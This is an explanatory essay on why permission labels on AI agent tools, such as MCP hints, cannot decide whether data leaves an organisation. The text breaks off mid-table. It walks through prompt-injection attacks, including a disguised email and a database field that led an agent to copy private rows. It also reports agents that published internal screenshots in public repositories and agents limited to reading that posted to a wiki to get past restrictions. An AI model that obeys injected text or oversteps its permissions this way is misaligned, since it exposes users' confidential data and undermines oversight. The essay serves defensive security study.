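# Why permission labels on AI agent actions cannot settle whether data leaves: environments, hidden channels and the limits of egress control

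## Agents, tools and permission labels

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and chooses its next step. Tools let it read a mailbox, search a disk, edit a document or fetch a web page. Some of these actions can do damage, so developers commonly give each tool a permission label in advance, such as "read-only" or "external communication". Software then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user, depending on the label.

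Developers use labels partly to prevent exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone not entitled to it. Exfiltration is one kind of egress, which means any flow of data out of a protected system, permitted or not. Mailing an invoice to the right customer is also egress. A label is attached to a tool, but where an action's data can end up also depends on the action's environment, meaning the access rights, client software, network, logging and other users around it.

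Agents get many of their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets one program offer tools to a model running in another. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) put downloads of MCP's main software kits at close to half a billion a month in July 2026. Tools that directly change something outside the model rose from 27% to 65% of usage between November 2024 and February 2026, according to an analysis by Stein of 177,436 published tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026).

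### The loop, and how an outsider gets into it

Suppose an employee asks an AI office assistant to read the week's mail about a relocation, find the related files and write a report. The model can only produce text, so a program called the client connects it to the tools. The client sends the model the request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a tool's name and some arguments, such as a mailbox search for messages that mention the move. The client passes the call to the software that carries it out, which in MCP is a server, and adds the result to the text the model reads. The model then requests another call, perhaps a file search, and the cycle repeats until it has saved the report and has no more calls to make.

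By that point the employee's instruction, the messages from strangers and the contents of the files all sit in one long text. This makes the agent vulnerable because, as Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, language models follow instructions in whatever they read and cannot reliably judge how much weight an instruction deserves based on where it came from. Willison, a software developer, coined the term prompt injection for the resulting attack, in which an attacker plants instructions in content that an agent will read so that the agent follows them. Anyone who can email the employee can try this attack on the office assistant.

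OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an attack on ChatGPT that outside researchers had reported. The attack was an email that looked like a routine follow-up about restructuring materials and listed a few ordinary tasks for the recipient. Further down, it stated that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user had asked for thorough research on the day's mail. The email contained no strange code for a filter to catch, and OpenAI compares detecting such a message to detecting a lie.

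Models have become better at refusing malicious instructions. OpenAI reports that most of the attempts it knows of to make ChatGPT pass on secrets from a conversation fail because of the model's safety training. But refusal is unreliable against a persistent attacker. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, describes work by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who adapted their methods to each of 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time, although most of the defences were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero. Permission labels are attractive because they move part of the decision into ordinary software, which doesn't follow instructions written in an email.

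### Run, ask or block

A client can run a labelled tool call automatically, ask the user first, or block it. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, part of the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes all three responses. In Manual mode, the agent reads files inside its working directories without asking, but it asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. A deny rule blocks the tools it covers in every mode, including the one that otherwise skips prompts. A similar policy for the office assistant might let it read mail and search files freely, require it to ask before saving anything, and block it from sending messages outside the company.

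Asking is the least dependable of the three. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users approve 93% of permission prompts. That rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless, but Anthropic also describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop checking closely what they approve. Anthropic responded by adding a mode in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place, and recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in that mode unless a setting changes it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification still relies on people. Its *Tools* page (2026) recommends that a human always be able to deny a call, and that clients show the user a tool's inputs before sending them to the server, expressly to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration".

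### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

MCP has had its own labels since March 2025. They are four optional true-or-false fields, which the protocol calls hints, and whoever writes the server fills them in.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Assumed if missing | What a client might do when true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | false | Skip the confirmation dialog |
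| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, where false would mean that it only adds | true | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments changes nothing further | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside entities, as web search does and a memory tool does not | true | Check the output for untrusted content and flag that the call crosses a trust boundary |

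The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. By default, a client should assume that a tool without hints writes, may make destructive changes, is unsafe to call repeatedly and interacts with external systems. The protocol's July 2026 revision kept this scheme, and the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no changes to any of the four hints.

A server's author can fill in the fields falsely, for example by marking a tool read-only when it deletes the user's files. The Model Context Protocol specification therefore requires clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and its schema adds that clients should never base decisions about tool use on hints from an untrusted one. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked what a client should do with a flag it cannot trust.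 The maintainers write in a later blog post that they compromised by calling every field a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. They add that anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot exfiltrate data should get it from network controls or from a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach.

Honest servers often omit permission hints. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 servers with 2,766 tools and found no hints on 58.8% of the tools. Of the servers that offered any tools, 72 annotated every one and 122 annotated none. Developers may also fill in hints without thinking about them. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) surveyed 98,291 tools on reachable remote servers and found that 52.8% were marked read-only but also set the destructive hint, which has no meaning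 for a read-only tool. Excluding one large publisher lowers that share to 26.0%.

Someone other than the server's author could assign the labels instead. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) used a language model to draft a class (read, write or administer) for each of 3,264 tools, based on the tool's name, its description and a short account of the scenario. An independent human rater chose the same class for 82% of a sample of 150 tools. Most disagreements were about whether a tool belonged in write or administer. The agreement is respectable, but it measures how similarly the model and the rater understood the descriptions and doesn't test whether those descriptions cover what happens when the tools run.

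A tool labelled read-only can still leak data. If the office assistant also has a tool that fetches web pages, the server's author can truthfully mark it read-only, since it changes nothing, and a client that checks only that hint will run it without asking. Yet Willison points out that any tool able to make a web request can carry stolen information to an attacker. The open-world hint is relevant, but the maintainers discuss mostly what may come in from outside, and much less what may go out. MCP also has no field for the sensitivity of data. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026) notes that a server cannot declare what class of data it is cleared to handle, so a client cannot check that clearance against the data it is about to send. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes replacing the optional hints with required tags, so that software could block any flow from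 data tagged private to a tool tagged as an external write.

### Labels for combinations

A label on one tool also does not show what several tools can do together. Searching mail is fairly harmless if an agent cannot send anything out, but much riskier if it can also post to the web. Willison's "lethal trifecta" therefore tests the whole set of tools. An agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to "externally communicate in a way that could be used to steal ...". Willison argues that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into fetching private data and sending it out. A single server may provide all three, as in Willison's example of GitHub's official MCP server. Through it, an agent could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private code repositories, and publish proposed changes that exposed the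 private code. More often, users combine the three themselves by adding tools from different vendors to one session, where no single vendor can see the combination.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the test into a design rule. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
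- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it "can change state or communicate externally".

If a task needs all three, the agent should not run autonomously and needs human supervision or some other reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant much like the one above. Its developers could drop [A] by letting it process mail only from trusted senders, drop [B] by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict [C] by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. An agent may also switch between pairs during a session. For instance, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

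The two schemes differ in their third condition. Willison's version covers communication that could leak data. Meta added changes of state because an injected instruction can do harm without stealing anything, for example by deleting records. Willison welcomed the addition for that reason.

Willison then objected that Meta's diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", including [A] with [C]. He argued that an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do damage even if it never touches private data, and that an exception for that pair would spoil the simplicity of the rule. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, private or not. An agent without [B] may write and communicate freely, but only with systems that do not matter to its user's security, as in a tight sandbox. Meta also changed "safe" to "lower risk" on the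 diagram. In its post, Meta describes the rule as a minimum that supplements established principles such as least privilege (giving a program no more access than its task needs), and warns that a design which satisfies it can still fail, for example when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

The reply answers the objection, but whether an agent has [B] now depends on which systems matter, and a developer cannot tell that from the list of tools. Property [C] has the same problem. When the office assistant saves its report to a folder, it changes state, so the action falls under [C] in Meta's wording wherever the folder is. Under Willison's wording, the action counts only if saving the file could help someone steal the data, which depends on who can open the folder.

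Developers draw the line between open-world and closed-world tools in different places. Outreach, a sales-software company, marks all its tools as open-world in *Tool Annotations* because they all reach its own backend. The documentation for Nuxt's MCP toolkit, which is used to build servers, includes a sample tool that deletes a user account, presumably from the application's own database. It marks the tool as closed-world, explaining that it does not interact with external systems. Both labels are defensible. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers allow that "external" might mean beyond the local machine or beyond the corporate network, depending on where the server runs. None of these labels records what "external" is relative to or who can see the data, and people must settle both before they can say whether the assistant's saved report has left the company.

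## When an action counts as external communication

The assistant's saved report has left the company if someone outside can learn something from it. To test for this, we need to know which people or systems can learn something from the report and which are allowed to.

- O(a,e) is the set of observers whose view would change if the data behind action a, run in environment e, were different.
- R(d) is the set of authorised readers of data d.

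The action leaks d when O(a,e) is not contained in R(d), in other words when at least one observer is not an authorised reader.

An observer's view is everything that reaches them because of the action, such as a file, a notification or a log line. The data behind an action include any text the agent sends and whatever influenced its decision to take the action. Using sets of authorised readers is an established technique. Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) use it in *FLOWSH*, an experimental command shell for AI agents.

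Communicating externally is different from leaking. An action is external relative to a boundary, such as the company's staff, if O(a,e) includes anyone outside it. Mailing an invoice to the right customer is external but leaks nothing, because the customer belongs to R(d). Conversely, an internal action can leak data. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub authentication token, which works much like a password, to an internal compute cluster. The token stayed inside the company, but it leaked if other employees could read it there.

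### Where the test comes from

The two-set test is an original formulation, but it derives from noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). SRI, the research institute where much of the theory was developed, describes it in terms of security domains, which are parts of a system under separate security rules. One domain does not interfere with another if no action by the first can influence what is later visible to the second.

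The test follows from this by replacing the first domain with the data d and the second with a single observer. The data do not interfere with that observer if changing them would not change the observer's view. O(a,e) is the set of all observers with whom the data do interfere. An action is free of leaks when d interferes with nobody outside R(d), that is, when O(a,e) is a subset of R(d). The environment e is a separate term because the same tool call may run in many different systems.

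Computer scientists wanted a definition of illegal information flow because access rules did not supply one. Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* make this point about the Bell–LaPadula model, a classic set of access rules for classified information. The model describes mechanisms that prevent illegal flows but does not define what it means for there to be none. Permission labels have the same gap, since a client can enforce them without any definition of "external".

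The test compares what an observer sees with what the same observer would have seen had the data been different. Suppose an agent reads a payroll file and then fetches a weather page. The request reveals something about the payroll if the agent fetched the page only because of something in the file, and nothing if it would have fetched the page whatever the file contained. The request is identical in both cases, so a person who inspects it alone cannot tell which happened. This is one reason why, as *Mathematical Models of Computer Security* puts it, simply outlawing certain behaviours cannot capture security properties. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so two runs may differ by chance. For agents, the test therefore compares how likely the observer is to see each result with the actual data and with different data.

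The test counts any difference in an observer's view, however small and whether or not anyone meant it as a message, so it also covers the side effects that Butler Lampson raised in 1973 as the "confinement problem". It gives a yes-or-no answer and does not measure how much the observer learns.

### The argument against fixed labels

The case against relying on a fixed label has three premises.

1. Whether an action leaks depends on who can observe its effects.
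2. The environment determines who can observe them.
3. Developers assign a fixed label without reference to the environment.

A fixed label can be correct everywhere only if the action sends data out in every environment where it will run, or in none of them. If the action sends data out in one environment but not in another, the label must be wrong in one of them, because it is the same in both. If the action is consistent across environments, a correct label exists, but the developer still has to choose it.

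Egress control is meant to keep outsiders from learning confidential information, so whether an action counts as external communication should depend on whether it lets them learn it. What the agent or its user intended is a sensible basis for assigning blame, but a contractor who opens a confidential file learns the same things whether the file was exposed by mistake or stolen.

Practice supports the second premise. Pushing code uploads changes to a repository, which may be private or public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the same push can be routine or an exfiltration depending on where the code lands, and the model that reviews the agent's actions now has information on whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Fixed labels suit tools that post to a public forum, because those posts reach outsiders in almost any environment.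 They work less well for general-purpose tools such as file writes, uploads and web requests.

The third premise describes how hints work in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), since a server's author writes them once for every client that will connect. MCP's maintainers call the open-world hint the one most sensitive to deployment context, and their working group on hints plans to discuss whether software should evaluate some hints at run time.

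A fixed label also doesn't account for the data being sent. The office assistant might mail a customer an invoice in the morning and, by mistake, the payroll in the afternoon. The tool, recipient, environment and observers are the same, but the customer is authorised to read only the invoice. A single label for the mail tool would be wrong for one of the two messages even if nothing around the tool changed.

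### One file write in four places

Suppose the office assistant finishes its report on the relocation and saves it. Only the company's staff may read the report. The tool call has the same name and text each time, and the folder could even have the same path on different computers.

| Where the report goes | Who can observe it | Does it leak? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A private disk | The employee | No |
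| A folder shared with a contractor | The employee and the contractor | Yes |
| A folder published as a website | Anyone | Yes |
| A private folder that the employee shares with the contractor a week later | The employee, then also the contractor | Not in the first week |

If the company had cleared the contractor to read the report, saving it to the shared folder would still be external communication, but it would not be a leak. The report would leak through the website whether or not the contractor was cleared.

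The folder that the employee shares later is harder to classify. If the write counts as a delayed leak, nobody could have classified it correctly from the access rights at the time. It is more practical to treat the sharing as a second action, with its own observers, and test it separately, because software can check an action when it happens but not what people will do later. The weakness of this approach is that sharing exposes everything in the folder, and the employee may not know or may have forgotten that the assistant put a confidential report there.

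Now suppose that the assistant saves 100 files in a month and that outsiders can see 5 of them. If the developer labels the tool "internal", the label is right for 95 files but wrong for the 5 exposed ones, which it was meant to flag. If the developer labels the tool "external", the label flags all 5 but is wrong about the other 95. Any fixed label therefore makes at least five errors. Software that checked each folder's access rights before writing could in principle avoid all errors except those caused by later changes in access.

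The reason for a rule about file writes may also have little to do with who can see the files. In auto mode, Anthropic's coding agent may edit files in its project directory without review, partly because version control records each change so that people can inspect it afterwards. That is a good reason not to worry much about damage, but it doesn't protect confidentiality if the directory feeds a public website, because strangers could read an edit before anyone on the team inspected it.

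### "Read-only" on the web

The web has long had its own version of the read-only label. Every request sent through HTTP, the protocol programs use to fetch web pages, names a method, such as GET to retrieve a page or POST to submit something for processing. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, classes a method as safe if its meaning is essentially read-only, so that "the client does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. GET is safe, as are the more specialised methods HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE. The distinction lets developers build search engines that follow links, and software that fetches pages ahead of time, without worrying that these requests will cause harm.

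Fielding then states that a server may still change state, or even cause harm, in response to a safe request. Most servers record every request in an access log, and following an advertisement often charges the advertiser's account. Some content-editing software puts commands such as deletion into web addresses. The standard obliges the owner to disable these commands for safe methods, because a program that only follows links could otherwise trigger them. A request with side effects still counts as safe if the client did not ask for the additional behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it".

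HTTP's notion of safety therefore settles only who is responsible for a change, so a safe request can still disclose information. When an agent fetches a page, the server's operator and anyone else who can read the server's log can see the address it requested. If confidential data influenced that address, these people belong to O(a,e), even if the server only performs a read.

The standard deals with that risk separately. A web form that uses GET puts what the user typed into the address, and Fielding warns that this may disclose sensitive data. One suggested remedy is to use POST, which carries the data in the body of the request. The standard's advice for keeping data out of web addresses is therefore sometimes to replace a safe method with one that is not on the safe list. This protects the data from people who can see the address but not the body, but the server's operator still receives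 it.

A newer HTTP method would make the label even less informative about outgoing data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2026), a draft from June, specifies a request that counts as safe even though it encloses content for the server to process. GET requests ordinarily carry no content. With QUERY, a client could send a whole document to a server and truthfully describe the request as read-only.

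A web request can inform outsiders without changing anything important, whereas saving a file to a private disk makes a change without informing them. Anthropic's auto mode partly accounts for this difference. Its built-in list of tools that skip review includes file reads and text searches, but the reviewing model checks web fetches.

Read-only restrictions can also fail to prevent writing. In 2026, OpenAI agents limited to reading the web posted on a public wiki, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

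### Assuming the worst

A cautious developer might accept that fixed labels will sometimes be wrong and choose the less dangerous error by marking every file write as external, much as MCP's defaults treat a tool without hints, and having the client ask the user each time. In the example of 100 writes, users would see 95 unnecessary prompts and have a chance to stop five exposures. If they always refused exactly those five, the policy would be worthwhile whenever one exposure did more harm than 19 unnecessary prompts (95 divided by 5), a condition that confidential data easily meets.

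Users do not reliably refuse the right prompts. They approved 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier figure and 97% by August 2026. To measure directly how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, telling them only that it was a coding study. In each session, it replaced one ordinary permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts.

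At a refusal rate of 13.6%, a user prompted about all 100 writes would stop an average of 0.7 of the five exposures. For asking to be worthwhile, an exposure would have to be about 140 times as bad as an unnecessary prompt. If the prompts came in one long session, the label alone would produce enough of them to take the user past the point where the testers had largely stopped paying attention.

These numbers are only a rough guide to other settings. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also making a case for its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the planted commands were meant to look dangerous, whereas a request to save a report in a familiar folder looks like ordinary work even if a contractor can open the folder, so users may well do worse on that kind of prompt.

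Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plausible explanation is that people pay attention to questions that are infrequent and that they have the information to answer. A worst-case label leads to many questions and gives users no information about who can read the folder.

The client could block all the writes instead of asking, which would stop the five exposures along with 95 pieces of legitimate work. Users are unlikely to tolerate that for long. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had ever used the mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions began in that mode.

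### Labelling each deployment

A company could also write its own labels for its own installation. As long as the environment stays fixed, this avoids the errors that arise when the same action runs in environments with different observers. The data still varies, so an "internal" label is safe in every case only if everyone who can observe the action may read everything the agent handles.

A sandbox is the practical way to get both conditions. The set of observers inside it stays the same between calls. If the user is the only person who can see into the sandbox and may read all the data inside it, writing a file there leaks nothing, and "internal" is a correct label for the tool. Anthropic describes sandboxes as high-maintenance, because developers must configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. An office assistant needs mail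 and shared files to be of much use, so it can do only part of its work in a sandbox.

Outside a sandbox, a deployment's label is correct until somebody changes the deployment. If an employee shares a folder after a week, every later write to it happens in a new environment, and the employee probably hasn't told whoever maintains the labels. An agent can be out of date in the same way. Anthropic lists honest mistakes as a cause of dangerous actions, and one of its examples is an agent believing that a resource is only for testing when other people share it.

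Auto mode replaces some of the fixed labels with a model that reviews actions using a description of the deployment. A company can list the web domains, cloud storage and internal services that count as inside. By default, only the code repository the agent is working in does. In the evaluation Anthropic published with the feature, the model missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented.

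Giving the reviewer more information about the environment seems to help it catch attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work and told Anthropic which ones the reviewer missed. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, including whether a repository was public and what state its files were in, along with rules for handling data. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a separate set it had kept back. This is what one would expect if the danger of an action depends on its surroundings, but Anthropic does not report the effect of each addition, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from knowing who could read the repository.

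Checking a destination just before the agent acts also leaves less time for the information to become outdated than labeling the action at installation does. But the decision then depends on a check of the environment rather than on a permission label.

### Judging whole sessions

Another approach, similar to Willison's trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two, is to judge the whole session instead of each action. For example, the Model Context Protocol maintainers mention a rule that would block open-world tools in any session that has accessed private data.

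This is an improvement because the history of a session provides information about R(d). Once an agent has read the payroll, software should assume that anything the agent does afterwards may carry payroll data, and a label on one tool doesn't contain that information. Suppose that 40 of the 100 file writes happen in sessions where the agent has read confidential material, and that these 40 include two of the five files that outsiders can see. If the tool is labelled "external" and the client applies the session rule by asking the user, it would show 40 prompts. Of these, 38 would be unnecessary, compared with 95 unnecessary prompts before.

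The rule still depends on correctly identifying which tools can send data to outsiders. Any place where data can end up is a sink, including a folder or a web address. If the developer has labelled the file tool "internal", the session appears unable to communicate externally, so the rule never applies and two confidential files reach outsiders without a prompt. The session's history cannot correct that label, because the agent may have read nothing that shows who can open the folder, so a person or a program has to check who can access each sink.

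## Shared folders and other places that outsiders can read

A tool call that saves a file usually doesn't specify who can read it. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a tool that agents use to create files in Google Drive. The agent supplies a title, the content and the parent folder's identifier, but there is no field for readers. The tool carries the same hints (open-world, not read-only and not destructive) whether the folder belongs to one employee or is open to the internet.

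The same server can supply the missing information, but only if the client requests it in separate file lookups. One field gives an item's visibility on a five-level scale from public to private. Another indicates whether people outside the organisation have access. A careful client could look up the parent folder before each write, but it would need both fields, because "private" in Google's scheme means only that the item isn't open to the public, to the company's domain or to people with a link. The owner may still have shared it with a contractor by name.

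### How a folder gets its readers

Each item in Google Drive has an access list. As Google explains to developers, each entry gives a role, such as reader or writer, to a user, a group, a whole domain or anyone. A group entry can cover hundreds of people, and it doesn't change when someone joins the group.

Most files inherit their permissions from the folder they are in. A folder's permissions pass down to everything inside it, including subfolders at any depth, and a folder moved into another one also inherits the new parent's permissions. Google Drive users used to be able to make exceptions for single files, which made it "difficult to know who has access within the hierarchy", according to Google's *Manage folders with limited and expansive access*. Google ended those exceptions in September 2025 (*Upcoming Change to Drive Sharing Permissions*, 2025). Anyone who can open a folder can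 now open everything in it, except subfolders with a "limited access" setting.

Under the new rule, checking who can read a folder before writing to it is more informative, because at least those people will be able to read the new file. The rule also means an agent cannot protect a sensitive report by restricting only that file. The agent has to create a limited-access folder and save the report there, which Google's tool allows.

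Links are harder to check. Microsoft offers three main kinds for files in OneDrive and SharePoint. A "specific people" link works only for those the sender names, who must sign in, and a "people in your organization" link works for any member who has it. An "Anyone" link works for whoever has it, without signing in, and recipients can forward it. Microsoft warns that access through such a link can't be audited. A reader has to get the link before opening the file, but nobody can list the people who have it or confirm that they are all authorised.

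Synchronisation can share a file without the agent making any network request. The agent may write to what looks like an ordinary folder on a laptop, and a separate program then copies the file to a shared folder online. In *Weird Drive Sharing permissions limitations*, a system administrator at the software company Odoo describes colleagues whose screenshots and videos sync automatically to a Drive folder, from which they send individual files to clients by link. The folder was open to the whole company by default. After Google's rule change, the administrator found that staff had to set the folder either to no access or to anyone with the link before they could continue. If an employee picks the second option, every file in the folder inherits that setting, including those never meant for a client.

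### Channels, tickets and database rows

Other workplace tools have the same property. Tarleton State University's *Microsoft OneDrive and Teams Sharing Behavior* notes that files kept in a Microsoft Teams site take their permissions from the team, so every member, including any guests, can open a file that an agent saves there. In many help-desk systems, staff can add to a ticket either an internal note or a reply that the customer sees, and the calls that create them may differ by one setting.

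Databases are a less obvious case because companies usually think of them as internal. Many applications show customers some of the rows and use a feature called row-level security to limit which ones each customer can read. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) outlines an attack on this arrangement that a team at General Analysis demonstrated in 2025, in a test database hosted by Supabase. An outsider put instructions into a text field, and a developer later used an agent that read the field. The agent, which had wider access than the outsider, fetched private data and wrote them into a field that the outsider could see.

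The write never left the company's database, so a label of "internal" would have looked right. Row-level security also worked as designed. It showed the outsider only the permitted rows, but the agent had copied private data into one of them. Supabase reports that no customer has suffered such a leak. Its developers wrapped query results in warnings to the model and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content, which reduced the risk without eliminating it. They also offer a read-only mode, which would block the write in this attack. Above all, they advise keeping agents away from production data, the live data of real customers.

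### Agents that published screenshots

Agents can expose data without any attacker. Glow's *PixelLeak*, published by a security company in September 2026, reports that developers' AI coding agents had posted more than 13,000 internal images publicly on GitHub. The images came from over 300 organisations, including a frontier AI lab.

According to *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026), developers had asked their agents to include before-and-after screenshots with a pull request (a proposed code change that colleagues review). GitHub's command-line program could add text to a pull request but could not attach a picture. A person would have dragged the image into a browser window, but the agents created public repositories for the images and linked to them in the private pull requests. The images included customer billing records and an internal payments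 console. Glow reproduced the behaviour in a laboratory, where the agent wrote that it had needed to host the images elsewhere so that reviewers could see them.

Unlike the assistant that saves to an existing folder, these agents chose the audience themselves when they made the repository public. Software that checked that choice could have stopped them, but a check on the later uploads would have needed to look up the repository's visibility. We can't tell from Glow's count how often agents do this, because nobody knows how many screenshots they handled safely.

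### Approved domains with many tenants

An allowlist of domains, a common defence that blocks every domain not on the list, would not have helped in the screenshot case. A company whose code is on GitHub has to let its coding agents reach GitHub, and the public repositories were on the same domain as the private ones. According to Heaton, 93% of the cases Glow found were in repositories under an employee's personal username, where checks on the company's own GitHub organisation would miss them.

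GitHub, Google Drive and OneDrive are multi-tenant services, where many unrelated customers have accounts on the same system. Approving the domain establishes which business runs the servers but not who will read the data, because an outsider can open an account there as easily as the company can. Approval is of little use unless it is limited to a specific account, repository or folder, and even then the people who can read that location may change.

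A domain rule also does not check what the agent sends, which is why Kim and colleagues call a fixed allowlist entry "either insecure or too restrictive". On a multi-tenant service, software has to check both what data a request carries and whose account will receive it.

### Access that widens after the write

Suppose an agent checks a repository, finds it private and saves its work there. If the owner makes the repository public a year later, everyone can read the code. GitHub's *Setting repository visibility* warns that the history and logs of the repository's automated jobs become public as well. GitHub makes the owner type the repository's name to confirm the change, which guards against picking the wrong repository but doesn't remind the owner what an agent once put in it. If the owner later makes the repository private again, any public forks (copies made by other users) stay public.

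Someone other than a file's owner can widen access to it. Drive lets an owner stop editors from sharing a file directly. Before September 2025, if a file with this setting was in a shared folder, changes to the folder's access applied to the file only when the file's owner made them. Now they apply no matter who makes them. To protect files that already had the setting, Google switched them to limited access in October 2025, but it does not do this for files whose owners turn the setting on later.

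Complete mediation is a security principle that requires a system to check every access. Portland State University's *Access Control and Authorization* also warns against reusing a stored decision after the underlying authority has changed. Storage services can follow the principle by checking permissions whenever somebody opens a file. The agent's client can't, because it checks only when the agent writes the data and has no control over later access. To guarantee that a write will stay safe, it would have to determine in advance whether any outsider could ever gain access.

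### The Harrison–Ruzzo–Ullman theorem

In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can answer this kind of question for access-control systems in general. They modelled such a system as an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the subject's rights over the object. Subjects are also objects, so they can have rights over one another and themselves.

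Each system has a fixed set of commands for changing the table. A command may first test whether certain rights are present. It then carries out one or more basic operations, which add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or an object. For example, a command for sharing a file might test whether Sam owns it and, if so, add "read" to Joe's cell for that file.

In this theory, a command "leaks" a right when it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. Even sharing a file with an authorised colleague counts, so this is not the same as a leak of data. A starting table is *unsafe* for a right *r* if some sequence of commands can leak *r*, and *safe* otherwise. The theorem is that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every system, starting table and right, whether the table is safe for that right.

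The proof uses Turing machines, which are simple abstract computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether it will ever reach a chosen final state. Harrison and colleagues showed how to build an access-control system that imitates any given machine:

1. Each tape cell that the machine has used becomes a subject. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
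2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state becomes another such right, given to the subject for the cell that the machine is reading.
3. Each possible move becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and adds the new ones. If the machine moves beyond the used part of the tape, the command also creates a new subject.
4. The system leaks the right that represents the final state exactly when the machine reaches that state.

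An algorithm that always decided safety would therefore also decide whether any given machine reaches its final state, which is impossible. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* (Tripunitara and Li, 2006) corrects two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the theorem still holds. It also proves that no algorithm can always decide the more specific question of whether a particular subject can gain a particular right to a particular object, such as whether the contractor can ever read the folder.

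The theorem does not prevent anyone from proving that one particular system is safe, and some restricted classes of system escape it:

- If every command performs a single basic operation, an algorithm exists. Such systems are unrealistic, since one command cannot both create a file and make somebody its owner.
- If no command can create subjects or objects, the table has a fixed size and safety is decidable. However, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which probably means that the time needed grows exponentially in the worst case.
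- Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in 1976 for which the time needed grows only in proportion to the system's size, as Bishop's textbook *Computer Security* recounts in *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*.
- In the Graham–Denning scheme, an early model of systems where owners decide who may use their files, the time grows at most with the cube of the size. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, supplied the algorithm, and they call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable wherever owners control sharing.

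Ordinary folder sharing is much more like the Graham–Denning scheme than like a system built to simulate a Turing machine, although groups, links and inheritance complicate it. The undecidability theorem is therefore probably not the main obstacle for an office assistant. The problem is that a safety analysis so often finds the system unsafe. Li and Tripunitara note that an untrusted owner can grant rights over a file to anyone, so their analysis takes a list of trusted subjects and assumes that they will not initiate any changes. For a company folder, that means assuming that no employee who can share it will ever do so, even by mistake. If one of them does, an outsider may get in.

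A finding of "safe" would also cover only access rights. The access matrix does not record what people do with text they have read. For example, a colleague with permission to read a report can paste it into an email.

### OpenAI's risk tiers

OpenAI's advice to administrators about Lockdown Mode considers who can see the data that an action writes. Lockdown Mode is an optional ChatGPT setting that restricts connections to the web and outside services so that a prompt injection has fewer ways to send data out. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*) and began extending it to personal accounts in June. In managed workspaces, administrators choose which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, sorts these choices into two tiers.

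| Tier | Action | OpenAI's advice or reasoning |
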